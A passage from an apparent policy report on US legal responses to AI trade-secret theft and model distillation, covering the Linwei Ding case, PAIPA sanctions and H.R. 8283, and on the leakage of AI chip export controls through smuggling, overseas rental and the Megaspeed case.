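| Economic Espionage Act, section 1831 | Stealing a trade secret, knowing or intending that this will benefit a foreign government or its agents | A jury, beyond reasonable doubt | Fine it, if it appears in court |
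| Tariff Act, section 337 | Unfair acts in importing articles that threaten or injure a US industry | The ITC, on the balance of probabilities | Stop its goods at the US border |
| Protecting American Intellectual Property Act | Significant theft of a US trade secret that threatens national security, foreign policy or the economy | The President, without a trial | Freeze its US property and restrict its banking |

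### The prosecution of Linwei Ding

An individual faces up to 10 years in prison for each count under section 1832 and up to 15 under section 1831. Larkfield can report a theft to the FBI, but prosecutors decide whether to bring charges. A criminal case helps Larkfield because federal agents can search the engineer's home and arrest him at the airport.

Ding, a Chinese citizen and US permanent resident, joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. According to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, prosecutors alleged that he uploaded confidential files to his personal cloud account from May 2022 to May 2023. The files described Google's AI chips, its networking cards, and the software that joins thousands of chips into a supercomputer for training models. Prosecutors first counted more than 500 files and later more than 1,000, and at trial they presented over 2,000 pages. Ding had taken know-how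 about computing infrastructure, which a rival could use to train many models.

Within weeks of the first upload, he was discussing a job as chief technology officer of Rongshu, a Chinese start-up. In 2023 he founded his own company in China, Zhisuan. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes a Zhisuan document about Google's computing platform: "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". Prosecutors alleged that while he promoted the company in China, an intern used his identification card to make it seem that he was at Google's office. Late that year he applied to a government-backed talent programme in Shanghai. In December he downloaded the files to his own computer, and less than two weeks later he left Google.

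In January 2026, after an 11-day trial, a San Francisco jury convicted Ding on seven counts under each section. The Indian Express' *Ex-Google engineer convicted in US for stealing AI secrets for Chinese company* (2026) reports that an FBI official called it the first conviction for AI-related economic espionage. On 20 August, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the seven espionage counts, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026).

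The judge held that no rational jury could have been sure that, between May 2022 and April 2023, Ding knew or intended that his actions would benefit the Chinese government. Ding applied to the talent programme months after that period, which hurt the prosecution's case. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes the judge calling the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble".

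The seven trade-secret convictions stood. On 1 September, Judge Chhabria sentenced Ding to a day less than 12 months in prison and two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay more than $189,000 in restitution. The range under federal sentencing guidelines was zero to six months, which the judge thought too low for what he called a "systematic, brazen effort to steal Google's property". For theft, the range depends heavily on the victim's loss, so such a low range suggests the loss was small or hard to prove. Larkfield could have the same difficulty showing a large loss from copied weights.

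The Justice Department has appealed to reinstate the espionage convictions, according to Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026), and Ding has appealed his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. At trial, his lawyers argued that the documents were not trade secrets.

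Ding was unusually easy to prosecute because he lived in the United States, stored the files in a Google account, and advertised his knowledge of Google's systems. Yet prosecutors have so far failed to prove a link to the Chinese state. If the ruling survives, a similar engineer who hopes mainly to get rich in China will usually face only section 1832, even if his plans fit Chinese government policy.

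### Defendants who stay abroad

If Ding had moved to Shanghai before his arrest, prosecutors could have charged him but probably not tried him. US courts do not begin a criminal trial without the defendant, and the United States has no extradition treaty with China. In 2014 a grand jury in Pittsburgh indicted five Chinese military officers for hacking American companies, and none of them has stood trial.

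Xu Yanjun, a Chinese intelligence officer, did stand trial because he travelled to Belgium in 2018 to meet a GE Aviation engineer. Belgium arrested and extradited him, and an American judge sentenced him to 20 years in prison. The United States returned him to China in a prisoner exchange in 2024. An indictment can therefore make foreign travel dangerous for Larkfield's former engineer, but he can avoid this by staying at home.

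When a government steals the weights, prosecutors may be able to charge a state-owned company that Larkfield could not sue. The Supreme Court held in *Türkiye Halk Bankasi v. United States* (2023) that the Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act does not apply to criminal cases. The company could still claim immunity under common law.

Prosecutors can also use the wire-fraud statute, which gives private companies no claim of their own. It covers schemes to obtain money or property by deception over the internet or telephone, so it might apply to a distiller that opened accounts under false names, even if the model's answers are not trade secrets. Under *Kousisis v. United States* (2025), paying full price would not by itself be a defense. Prosecutors would still have to convince a court that what the distiller obtained was property. In April 2026 the House committee on China recommended referring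 distillation cases to the Justice Department, according to The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms*. No prosecution seems to have followed.

### Stopping products at the border

Section 337 acts against goods, so Larkfield does not need an American court to have jurisdiction over the company that made them. If the ITC finds a violation, it can order customs officers to exclude the goods, even if the foreign company ignores the case. The ITC usually decides within about a year and a half, but it cannot award damages, and the President has 60 days to reject an order on policy grounds.

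*TianRui v. ITC* (2011) concerned a secret process for making steel railway wheels. Amsted, an American manufacturer, had licensed it to a Chinese foundry, Datong. A rival, TianRui, failed to get a licence and hired nine people from Datong, who brought the process with them. The theft took place entirely in China, but TianRui's wheels were entering the United States.

The Federal Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld an import ban by two votes to one. It reasoned that the statute regulates imports, so the ITC could consider what had happened abroad when deciding whether the imports were unfair. Amsted no longer used the process in its American factories, but it made competing wheels there by another method, and harm to that business was enough. Section 337 can therefore help where the DTSA may not when a theft is carried out wholly abroad, provided the thief sends goods to the United States.

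This law is hard to apply to software because of *ClearCorrect v. ITC* (2015). ClearCorrect's Pakistani affiliate designed digital models of patients' teeth and sent the files to Texas, where the company printed the models and used them to make dental aligners. The ITC treated the files as imported articles and ordered ClearCorrect to stop importing them. The Federal Circuit reversed, again by two to one, holding that "articles" means material things. The case concerned patents, but section 337 uses the same word for trade secrets.

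Suppose Larkfield's competitor puts stolen weights on a public website, and an American company downloads them. No article crosses the border, so the ITC can do nothing. The same is true if the competitor keeps the weights in Shanghai and sells the model's answers over the internet. If the competitor installs the model in household robots and ships them to Los Angeles, the ITC could exclude the robots. A hard drive containing the weights would also be an article, but anyone who could send the weights electronically would not need to ship the drive.

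Section 337 may be more useful against stolen hardware know-how. If a Chinese manufacturer used Ding's files to make networking cards and exported them to the United States, Google would have a case much like Amsted's. Section 337 also covers "unfair acts" more broadly, so Larkfield might argue that distillation through false accounts is unfair even if it takes no secret. That argument is untested, and Larkfield could use it only against a physical product that contained the distilled model.

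### Sanctions for stealing a secret

Congress enacted the *Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022* (PAIPA) in January 2023. The Act requires the President to report each year on foreign persons who knowingly took part in or benefited from significant theft of an American trade secret. "Knowingly" includes cases where the person should have known. The Act also covers those who gave the thief significant support, companies that the thief owns or controls, and the chief executives and directors of the companies involved.

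For each company in the report, the President must choose at least five sanctions from a list of twelve. These include:

- freezing its property in the United States;
- adding it to the Entity List;
- barring American banks from lending it more than $10 million a year;
- stopping its foreign-exchange dealings and bank transfers under US jurisdiction;
- forbidding Americans to buy significant amounts of its shares or debt; and
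- refusing visas to its senior officers.

For a foreign individual, the Act requires both a property freeze and a visa ban. The President can waive any of these sanctions in the national interest. The Act does not authorize bans on imports of goods, and it expires in January 2030.

The government did not use it for more than three years. The first sanctions came on 24 February 2026 and concerned hacking tools, according to King & Spalding's *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026). Peter Williams, a manager at an American defence contractor, had stolen eight components of such tools and sold them for cryptocurrency to Operation Zero, a Russian broker. He received 87 months in prison. The State Department sanctioned Operation Zero, its owner Sergey Zelenyuk, and an affiliate in the United Arab Emirates. It chose the property freeze, the limit on loans,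 and the bans on foreign exchange, bank transfers and investment for the two companies.

The second and latest use, on 19 October 2026, was the first against Chinese companies. The State Department sanctioned Ding's company Zhisuan, the start-up investor MiraclePlus and three MiraclePlus affiliates. The department said MiraclePlus had given Zhisuan seed money in exchange for a stake. The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case* reports that MiraclePlus denied investing in Zhisuan and said it had received no warning. MiraclePlus can ask for removal or sue, but American courts usually defer to the government's factual findings on national security.

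The Ding case shows that PAIPA is much easier for the government to use than section 1831. PAIPA does not require any benefit to a foreign government, so the August ruling was no obstacle, and no jury had to find that MiraclePlus did anything wrong. But the Act covers only theft since 5 January 2023, which leaves out Ding's first seven months of uploads. It also applies only to foreign persons. A US permanent resident does not count as one, which may explain why the State Department sanctioned Ding's company and not Ding.

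The sanctions may hurt MiraclePlus more than Zhisuan, because an investor that backs many start-ups needs banks and partners abroad. The sanctions also give other investors a reason to ask where a founder's technology came from.

China responded within a week. On 26 October its commerce ministry published draft rules on protecting Chinese trade secrets, according to Steptoe's *Sanctions Update* (2026) of 2 November. The draft would let the ministry bar a foreign company accused of infringement from trading with China or investing there. Unlike PAIPA, it would let the ministry act before any threatened harm had occurred. An American developer that hires engineers from Chinese competitors could therefore face similar treatment.

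### Washington's response to distillation

On 23 April 2026 the White House science office issued a memorandum, NSTM-4, signed by its director, Michael Kratsios. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* quotes the memorandum's finding that foreign entities, mainly in China, were running "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns to distill U.S. frontier AI systems". The memorandum promised to share information with developers, work with them on best practices, and "explore a range of measures" against those responsible, but it imposed no penalties.

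A week earlier, Representatives Bill Huizenga and John Moolenaar had introduced the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*, H.R. 8283. It defines a "model extraction attack" as the unauthorised extraction of a closed model's capabilities to replicate, develop, train or improve another model. The attacker must also have evaded access controls, used false credentials, or broken terms that forbid using the model for this purpose.

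Some facts would be easier to establish under the bill than in a lawsuit. The government could infer the purpose of the questions from their number, timing and pattern. The bill might still cover a company that claimed to have used the answers only to test its own model, because testing can help to "develop" or "improve" a model.

Within 180 days of enactment, the government would have to identify the attackers and the foreign companies that sell fraudulent accounts to them. It would then publish a list of attackers. A committee of departments would vote on adding companies to the Entity List, along with affiliates they own at least half of. The President could also choose to freeze the property of attackers and account sellers.

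As introduced, the bill appears to require the Entity List vote only for attacks after the first assessment. The campaigns Anthropic reported in 2026 would therefore not force a vote, although they could justify a property freeze. The bill also gives Larkfield no right to sue.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved H.R. 8283 by 43 votes to none on 22 April, after amending it to move most of the State Department's duties to Commerce. The bill does not appear to have passed the House by early December. Hansen (2026), in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, was still urging Congress to pass it in mid-November. It is not among the three chip bills that congressional leaders have agreed to add to the annual defence act. If it does not pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will control both chambers of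 the next Congress, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

Fedasiuk recounts that on 21 July Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened to sanction Chinese laboratories that had built their models on "theft", and that the next day Kratsios accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic's Fable. In an 8 September advisory, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of industrial-scale distillation.

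The advisory does not prohibit dealing with the six, but it may matter in a later case. A reseller that supplies one of them with accounts will find it harder to argue that it could not have known what the accounts were for.

### Has anyone been sanctioned for distillation?

As of early December 2026, the US government does not appear to have sanctioned any company or added one to the Entity List for distillation. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) found no such listing by mid-October. Both uses of PAIPA concerned stolen files or tools.

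DeepSeek was nearly listed for a reason other than distillation, its contribution to China's military and intelligence services (Collins, 2026, *The US almost blacklisted DeepSeek for contributing to China’s military and intelligence*). *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that a committee of departments approved adding it and more than 100 other Chinese companies to the Entity List, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing. Diplomatic concerns could also stop a listing over distillation, even after the departments had approved it.

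The strongest measure so far against a company accused of distillation is a purchasing ban. Steptoe's *Sanctions Update* (2026) of 26 October reports that on 20 October the Department of Homeland Security ordered federal civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products from their systems. The order also covers tools built on DeepSeek's open-source code. It is based on the risk that DeepSeek sends government data to China, so a company that kept distilling could avoid a similar order by handling data differently.

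In November the Republican chairmen of two House committees proposed extending the federal restrictions to other Chinese developers, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*.

### The case for sanctions

IAPS's March memo, *AI Distillation Attacks*, argues that distillers break the rules because they expect almost no penalty. It says the accused companies presumably knew they were violating the developers' terms. Resellers, who earn more when customers ask more questions, have no reason to stop them. IAPS therefore wants the government to consider both Entity List designations and PAIPA sanctions, which could also reach the resellers.

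Fedasiuk would sanction laboratories for fraud, such as setting up networks of false accounts, but not for distillation itself. A laboratory that trains on the open internet, or on a model released for anyone to use, would not be a target. This rule is better than punishing a company because its model resembles an American one, since the resemblance may have an innocent explanation.

The Entity List has a firmer legal basis than PAIPA because the government can list a company without identifying a trade secret. PAIPA uses the DTSA's definition of a trade secret, so the government would face the same difficulty as Larkfield in showing that a model's answers contain one. IAPS admits that applying PAIPA to distillation would be a novel interpretation.

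Its follow-up memo, also called *AI Distillation Attacks*, asks Congress to add a clause to H.R. 8283 that would treat the attackers as having engaged in activity connected to significant trade-secret theft. The clause would help the government impose sanctions, but it would not change the DTSA. The President could then punish the attackers' conduct as theft even though Larkfield might still lose a lawsuit over it.

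### Objections and replies

Maldonado, in *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law*, supports H.R. 8283 but thinks it defines an attack too broadly. Companies write their own terms of service and can change them at any time, so a developer could make harmless conduct grounds for federal sanctions. She would require both account fraud and systematic extraction, and would explicitly protect academic research and security testing.

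The bill's text supports her criticism, because one part of its definition of an "entity of concern" covers any foreign person that conducts an extraction attack, with no mention of China or Russia. A French start-up could open an account in its own name, break the terms by training on the answers, and become eligible for the attackers list. Maldonado's narrower definition would exclude the start-up but still cover the campaigns Anthropic described.

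She also worries that the government would rely on the developers' accusations, and proposes a public summary of the evidence for each listing. The September advisory partly addresses this concern, because government agencies have now made the accusation themselves. But a company on the list would still need to see enough of the evidence to dispute it.

Some large American companies have also objected. Nvidia and Microsoft signed an open letter in July, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that American companies should "absolutely" use Chinese models that cost less than American ones. Nvidia has an obvious interest in selling chips to whoever runs those models, but other American companies do depend on them. Anysphere, which makes the Cursor programming tool, built its main model on one from Moonshot, and Airbnb uses Alibaba's models in customer support.

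If Treasury froze Moonshot's property, Anysphere would have to work out whether it could legally keep using weights it had already downloaded. Just Security accepts that such sanctions would raise hard questions for American companies and require cloud providers to screen customers more carefully. It proposes that the government issue general licences and give businesses time to adjust. That would probably protect Anysphere's existing product, though perhaps not its plans to use Moonshot's next model.

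The sanctions might also be a weak deterrent. Chinese developers already need licences for advanced chips because of where they are headquartered, so an Entity List designation would restrict them less than it would most companies. They may also have few US assets for Treasury to freeze. Fedasiuk concedes that a determined laboratory could hide its purchases behind data-labelling firms or resellers in third countries, and that nobody can recall weights a company has already released.

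The most encouraging precedent for sanctions comes from the chip industry. In October 2018, Commerce put the Chinese chipmaker Fujian Jinhua, then accused of using secrets stolen from the American company Micron, on the Entity List. Jinhua's American equipment suppliers withdrew, and its plans for mass production collapsed within months. Prosecutors also charged Jinhua with economic espionage over the same secrets, but a judge acquitted it in 2024. The listing worked because Jinhua's factory needed American machines and engineers to service them. A company that mostly needs answers from an AI model online, which it can buy through someone else, is much harder to cut off.

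Fedasiuk replies that sanctions do not have to stop distillation completely to be worthwhile. If the government also listed the intermediaries, distillers would have to use slower, smaller and more expensive channels. Sanctions could also drive away the Western business customers that distillers are trying hard to win. This seems plausible for Alibaba, which has a large international business, but less so for a laboratory that gives its models away and earns most of its money in China.

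Just Security argues for optional sanctions because the President can bargain with them, for example by withholding them if a laboratory closes its false accounts. But the threat loses force if the President never carries it out, and the decision to spare DeepSeek gives Chinese companies some reason to doubt it.

The developers' own defences may already be doing part of this work. In late November, The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reported that American companies' safeguards against distillation were slowing Chinese releases. The AI Cyber Defense Act, a bill introduced in October, would build on this approach through voluntary federal standards for detecting and preventing distillation, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards*. IAPS can answer that distillers adapt, as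 MiniMax did within a day of a new model's release, and that only the government can also penalise failed attempts.

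## How well have export controls on AI chips held?

The United States has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. So far the controls have made computing power scarcer there but have not come close to cutting it off. Export controls should work better on advanced chips than on anything else in AI, because the chips are expensive physical goods and nearly all of them come from a handful of designers and factories. Access to a model is harder to control, since a company can buy the model's answers over the internet through somebody else's account.

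### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of about 660,000 Nvidia H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch AI counts in H100-equivalents because chips differ so much in computing power; a newer B200, for example, is worth about two and a half H100s. The central estimate would be roughly a third of China's total computing power, excluding what Chinese companies rent abroad.

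Epoch AI estimated the amount of computing power smuggled into China in two ways. The first began with the chips that indictments and press investigations describe as diverted or missing, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI lowered this total to account for false allegations and chips that never reached China, then scaled it up to account for undetected smuggling. The scaling is mostly guesswork. It assumes that about a quarter of smuggled computing power is detected, a figure based partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud. This method gave about 530,000 H100-equivalents. The second method multiplied the number of dealers in China by the amount each seems to sell, and gave about 700,000.

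Nearly nine-tenths of the alleged diversion comes from two cases, Supermicro and Megaspeed, and the allegations in both were unproven when Epoch AI published its estimate in April. The Megaspeed figure is based on an inventory shortfall. The company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia had catalogued only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. If the other 50,000 were in storage, the estimate is too high. Epoch AI allowed for the possibility that Megaspeed had diverted nothing, which is one reason the range is so wide.

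Other estimates are similar but not independent. CNAS (2025) searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. It estimated from these listings and press reports that smugglers brought in about 140,000 chips in 2024. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, published in spring 2026, built on the CNAS figure to estimate 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025. Epoch AI used CNAS's method for counting dealers.

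Trade statistics provide a better check on smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. At the prices in the Supermicro case, the difference would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents. Some of the difference may not be due to smuggling, because two countries often record the same shipment differently, especially if it passes through Hong Kong.

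The dealers can advertise because selling a smuggled chip is not illegal inside China. Buyers do not always hide their purchases either. C4ADS (2026), a research group in Washington, read Chinese procurement records and found universities and research institutes buying at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips as part of larger contracts between July 2025 and January 2026. Most of the buyers had ties to the government and the defence industry. The EAR cover those sales as in-country transfers, but American officials cannot seize the chips from a university in China.

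### Chips rented abroad

Chinese companies probably get more computing power from data centres in other countries than from smugglers. ChinaTalk's estimates of everything available to them look like this:

| Source | H100-equivalents | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1.3 million |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
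| Remote use abroad | 1.03 million | 600,000–1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

If the central figures are right, slightly more than half of the total comes from smuggling or remote use.

The ChinaTalk article calls its figure for remote use its most uncertain. It adds up known projects, then multiplies the total to account for undiscovered ones. The largest known project is a cluster in the Malaysian state of Johor that ByteDance uses through Oracle. The four big American cloud companies would not tell ChinaTalk what share of their computing power serves Chinese firms. A second ChinaTalk article estimated how much computing power China's AI companies need and also reached 2.8 million. That article acknowledges a good deal of guessing, so the match may be partly luck.

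ChinaTalk also doubts that Chinese companies can use these chips for large training runs, because of the delay in sending data over long distances. The delay would be a problem for a company training one model across many scattered sites, but it matters much less when all the chips are in one building in Johor and only the engineers are in Beijing. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reported in May that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their latest language models in South-East Asian data centres.

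Chinese companies have also gained access to advanced chips without smuggling, by renting them from foreign cloud providers. In December 2025 Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 Nvidia B200 chips. Carnegie described such arrangements as neither clandestine nor illicit under the law at the time. The Tencent deal involves about 50 times the computing power that triggers a licence requirement under BIS's November 2026 rule. Many Chinese customers in the region have contracts of five to seven years, so the rule will interrupt deals that both sides thought lawful when they signed.

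### Prosecutions and fines

By November 2026, US prosecutors had charged 17 defendants in six investigations into smuggling billions of dollars' worth of chips, according to a government statement summarised in The Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026). Charges have so far been much more common than convictions.

One clear success is the case against Hao Global, a Texas company. The company and its owner pleaded guilty in October 2025 in a case about exporting or trying to export at least $160 million of H100s and H200s. Epoch AI counts 1,776 H100s from the case as having reached China, less than 0.3% of its central estimate of all smuggling.

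The largest case began in March 2026, when prosecutors charged three people connected with the American server maker Supermicro, including one of its founders, but not the company itself. They allege that the three sent $2.5 billion of servers to a front company that passed most of them on to China. According to the indictment, $510 million worth went to China in April and May 2025 alone. Prosecutors also allege that the three set out dummy servers to fool auditors, so even a visit to the warehouse might not have exposed the scheme.

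Prosecutors in Florida charged four people in November 2025 over a scheme that had sent 400 older A100 chips to China. Their front company, Janford Realtor, had never sold a house despite calling itself an estate agency.

The big civil penalties have gone to well-known companies for products other than AI chips. Seagate agreed to pay $300 million in 2023 for selling hard drives to Huawei. The drives were foreign-made, so the case depended on a foreign direct product rule. Cadence, which makes chip-design tools, agreed in 2025 to pay about $140 million over sales to a Chinese military university and also pleaded guilty to a crime. In February 2026 Applied Materials agreed to pay $252 million for sending chipmaking equipment to the Chinese manufacturer SMIC through South Korea.

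BIS could collect fines from all three companies because they have large American businesses to protect. A front company in Kuala Lumpur can close the day after its last shipment, which makes a fine hard to collect. The threat of a fine therefore probably mainly influences suppliers, who then have to decide which customers to trust.

### Megaspeed

In the Megaspeed case, the suspect and the chips are both outside the United States. Megaspeed is a Singaporean cloud company that grew out of a Chinese gaming business and took its present name in March 2023. By November 2025, it and its affiliates had imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware, more than any other buyer in South-East Asia, according to The Straits Times' *Megaspeed on US blacklist*.

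Commerce opened an investigation in 2024 after noticing signs of possible chip diversion. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June, BIS agents and Singaporean officers inspected Megaspeed and interviewed its chief executive. Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list the same month. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation, and by late November 2026 it had announced no charges.

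Singapore had been investigating separately since February 2025. It does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, so its police looked for false declarations about the servers, which would break Singaporean law. The Straits Times' *Police probe into Alice Huang found insufficient evidence of offences* reports that the companies under investigation had exported servers through Singapore to Malaysia, and the police wanted to know whether they had gone on from there. The police asked the US authorities to help them get records from Supermicro in July 2025 and several times after that, and say they received little.

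This failure is odd because the American government wanted to know where the servers had gone and had power over the American supplier whose records Singapore needed. The government may have been protecting its own criminal case, though it has not said so. In February 2026 Singapore concluded that it had too little evidence against Megaspeed's former chief executive. It returned her passport, and she left the country the same day. Singapore is still investigating six other people, none of whom has been there since the inquiry began.

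Indonesia helped more directly when its police searched Megaspeed's local subsidiary early in 2026 at the FBI's request. They found server racks, apparently still packed, but no processors, according to The Straits Times' *Indonesian police find empty server racks during raid on Megaspeed subsidiary* (2026). Investigators believe much of Megaspeed's hardware went on to China, possibly by private jet, but the newspaper's evidence for this is weak because it comes from one anonymous official. NDTV's *Months Before Nvidia Row, US Urged Indonesia To Raid Megaspeed Unit* (2026) reports that Reuters separately found shipping records showing that the subsidiary had imported H100s and other Nvidia hardware between 2024 and 2026. The suppliers included a subsidiary of the Taiwanese company Gigabyte, so Nvidia's own refusal to sell may not have stopped every delivery.

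On 23 November 2026 BIS put Megaspeed and six other companies on the Entity List, citing a significant risk that they were diverting advanced chips or might start to. It did not have to prove that any of them had broken the law.

Six of the seven firms are Megaspeed, its parent Swiftdata, and others that BIS connects with them. The seventh, Apex Enterprise Solutions, belongs to the Chinese technology group Alibaba. According to The Business Times' *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms*, Apex lent money to Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary Speedmatrix, which pledged its computer equipment as security. The New York Times had reported that Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data centre in Johor.

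The companies deny wrongdoing. Alibaba told the state-run Chinese newspaper Global Times that the listing was "erroneous because Apex has never diverted advanced computing chips". MSFusion, a Malaysian company on the list, denied any equity links with Megaspeed, although Megaspeed had called it a wholly owned subsidiary in 2024. Megaspeed says it complies with US export law and has hired an American law firm to count its processors. If the firm publishes its count, the figures should show whether Megaspeed still has the 50,000 processors missing from Nvidia's catalogue.

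Alibaba's denial may be true even if the report about Johor is accurate, because lending money to a data centre and using its chips over the internet is not diversion in the ordinary sense. However, BIS now maintains that some remote use already needed a licence. The listing describes no specific violation by Apex, so outsiders cannot tell whether the government suspects smuggling or objects to the rental.

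Alibaba says it will use every legal avenue. In October it won an initial ruling against the Pentagon, which had put it on a separate list of companies said to help China's military. The Commerce Department will probably be harder to beat in court, because the export-control statute exempts its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) from the law under which companies normally challenge federal agencies.

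None of the seven Entity List entries carries the footnote 4 designation, which extends the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) to many more foreign-made products. Chris McGuire, a former White House official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, argues that without it the listing will do almost nothing to stop Megaspeed from buying Nvidia's chips, because nearly all of them are made in Taiwan. According to Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips*, however, a different foreign direct product rule already covers advanced chips worldwide.

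The reply is right about advanced chips. Megaspeed would have needed a licence for them in Singapore or Malaysia anyway under the November rule, and the listing makes a refusal much more likely. McGuire has a reasonable concern about the other equipment a data centre needs, because without a footnote 4 designation Megaspeed may still be able to buy weaker processors and networking chips made abroad with American machines. BIS has given Chinese companies this designation in similar cases and has not explained why it didn't do so here.

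BIS also listed PT Megaspeed International as a Malaysian company. Malaysia's trade ministry replied that, according to official records, the company is not Malaysian and does not run a data centre or rent space in one in Malaysia. The Business Times reports that it is Megaspeed's Indonesian subsidiary.

### Help from other governments

Malaysia's response to the listing may affect Megaspeed sooner than the listing itself. The Entity List can stop new American technology from reaching the company, but it does not stop Megaspeed from using the chips it already has. Malaysia's investment agency is advising every data-centre operator in the country not to host, lease space to or provide services to the listed companies. If operators follow that advice, Speedmatrix will have no data centre in the country where it can run its servers.

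In June 2025 Malaysia's trade ministry said that servers with Nvidia chips were not controlled goods under Malaysian law, according to Malay Mail's *Miti reviewing trade compliance* (2025). A company that sent them on to China would have broken American law but perhaps not Malaysian law. A month later Malaysia began requiring a permit to export high-performance American AI chips or move them through the country, so its customs officers can now stop a shipment for breaking Malaysian law.

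Singapore still relies on fraud law. In February 2025 it charged three men with lying to suppliers about who would receive servers. Its home affairs minister said, "We have no visibility beyond our borders", according to CNA's *Probe on Nvidia exports*. A fraud charge requires a lie, so it would not cover a Singaporean buyer who openly told its supplier that the servers were going to Shanghai.

Richer allies also have gaps in their legal powers. *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority* (Allen and Goldston 2025), a report for the think tank CSIS, compares the powers of the European Union, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan with American ones. Most allied systems grew out of international agreements on weapons, under which every member has to approve an item before it goes on the common list. Russia belongs to the main agreement on dual-use goods, the Wassenaar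 Arrangement, so a new control aimed at Russia or its friends is unlikely to be approved. The United States avoids this problem by imposing controls on its own. Many of its allies have no equivalent of the Entity List or the foreign direct product rule.

But Allen and Goldston also find that allies can generally impose some controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment outside those agreements. Allies that have not matched American rules may lack the staff or the will to do so. Their controls matter most for equipment, because the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. A Dutch decision to sell these machines to China would weaken the controls more than a great deal of smuggling would.

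BIS has few people to check what happens abroad. In 2024 it had fewer than 600 employees and a budget of about $191 million; Megaspeed spent roughly 24 times that amount on Nvidia hardware. A single export control officer covered South-East Asia and Australasia. Congress has since raised the budget by more than a fifth. Even a much larger BIS would need permission for each visit, and inspectors who find the right number of servers cannot be sure that the servers will still be there a few days later.

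Staffing does not fully explain the delay in listing Megaspeed. Seventeen months passed between the inspection in Singapore and the listing, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent publicly complained about the delay. BIS listed almost no one in that time. The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026) reports that the last additions before Megaspeed came in October 2025. Over the same period, the administration spared DeepSeek and many others to avoid friction with Beijing.

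### The rule that Washington traded away

On 30 September 2025 BIS published its Affiliates Rule to stop listed companies from buying through subsidiaries with other names. The rule automatically extends the restrictions to any foreign company in which one or more listed parties together own at least 50%, so a company owned 30% by one listed party and 20% by another is covered.

The Affiliates Rule lasted six weeks. The United States agreed to suspend it, and China in return suspended its export restrictions on rare earths, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026). China refines most of the world's supply of these metals, which are used in magnets, motors and weapons. The Federal Register notice (2025) suspended the rule from 10 November 2025 to 9 November 2026 and provided for it to resume automatically the next day.

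On 9 November 2026, BIS extended the suspension of its 50% Rule through 10 January 2027, as Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026) explains. The new date matches an extension of the wider US-China trade truce. BIS did not change or repeal the rule, so it will return in January unless the two governments make another deal. The National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* advises exporters to start checking now who owns their customers.

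The Megaspeed listing shows the effect of the suspension. If the rule had been in force, listing Swiftdata would have automatically restricted Megaspeed and its wholly owned subsidiaries. Instead, BIS had to name each company, and Megaspeed's owners can register a new one that is not on the list. Even with the rule in force, an ownership test would not help with MSFusion until someone finds out who owns its only shareholder, which records show is now a Cayman Islands company.

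The trade is defensible, since a Chinese cutoff of rare earths would have hurt American factories at once, whereas the Affiliates Rule would have worked slowly. BIS expected the year's suspension to reduce licence applications by only 245, though that figure leaves out companies that would have dropped a customer without applying. But the bargain also showed China that it can negotiate relief from an export control. A private right has a similar weakness, since its owner can settle a lawsuit for money, but the injured company decides what its claim is worth. Larkfield would have no say if Washington traded away the control that kept chips from its competitor.

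### Have the controls slowed Chinese AI?

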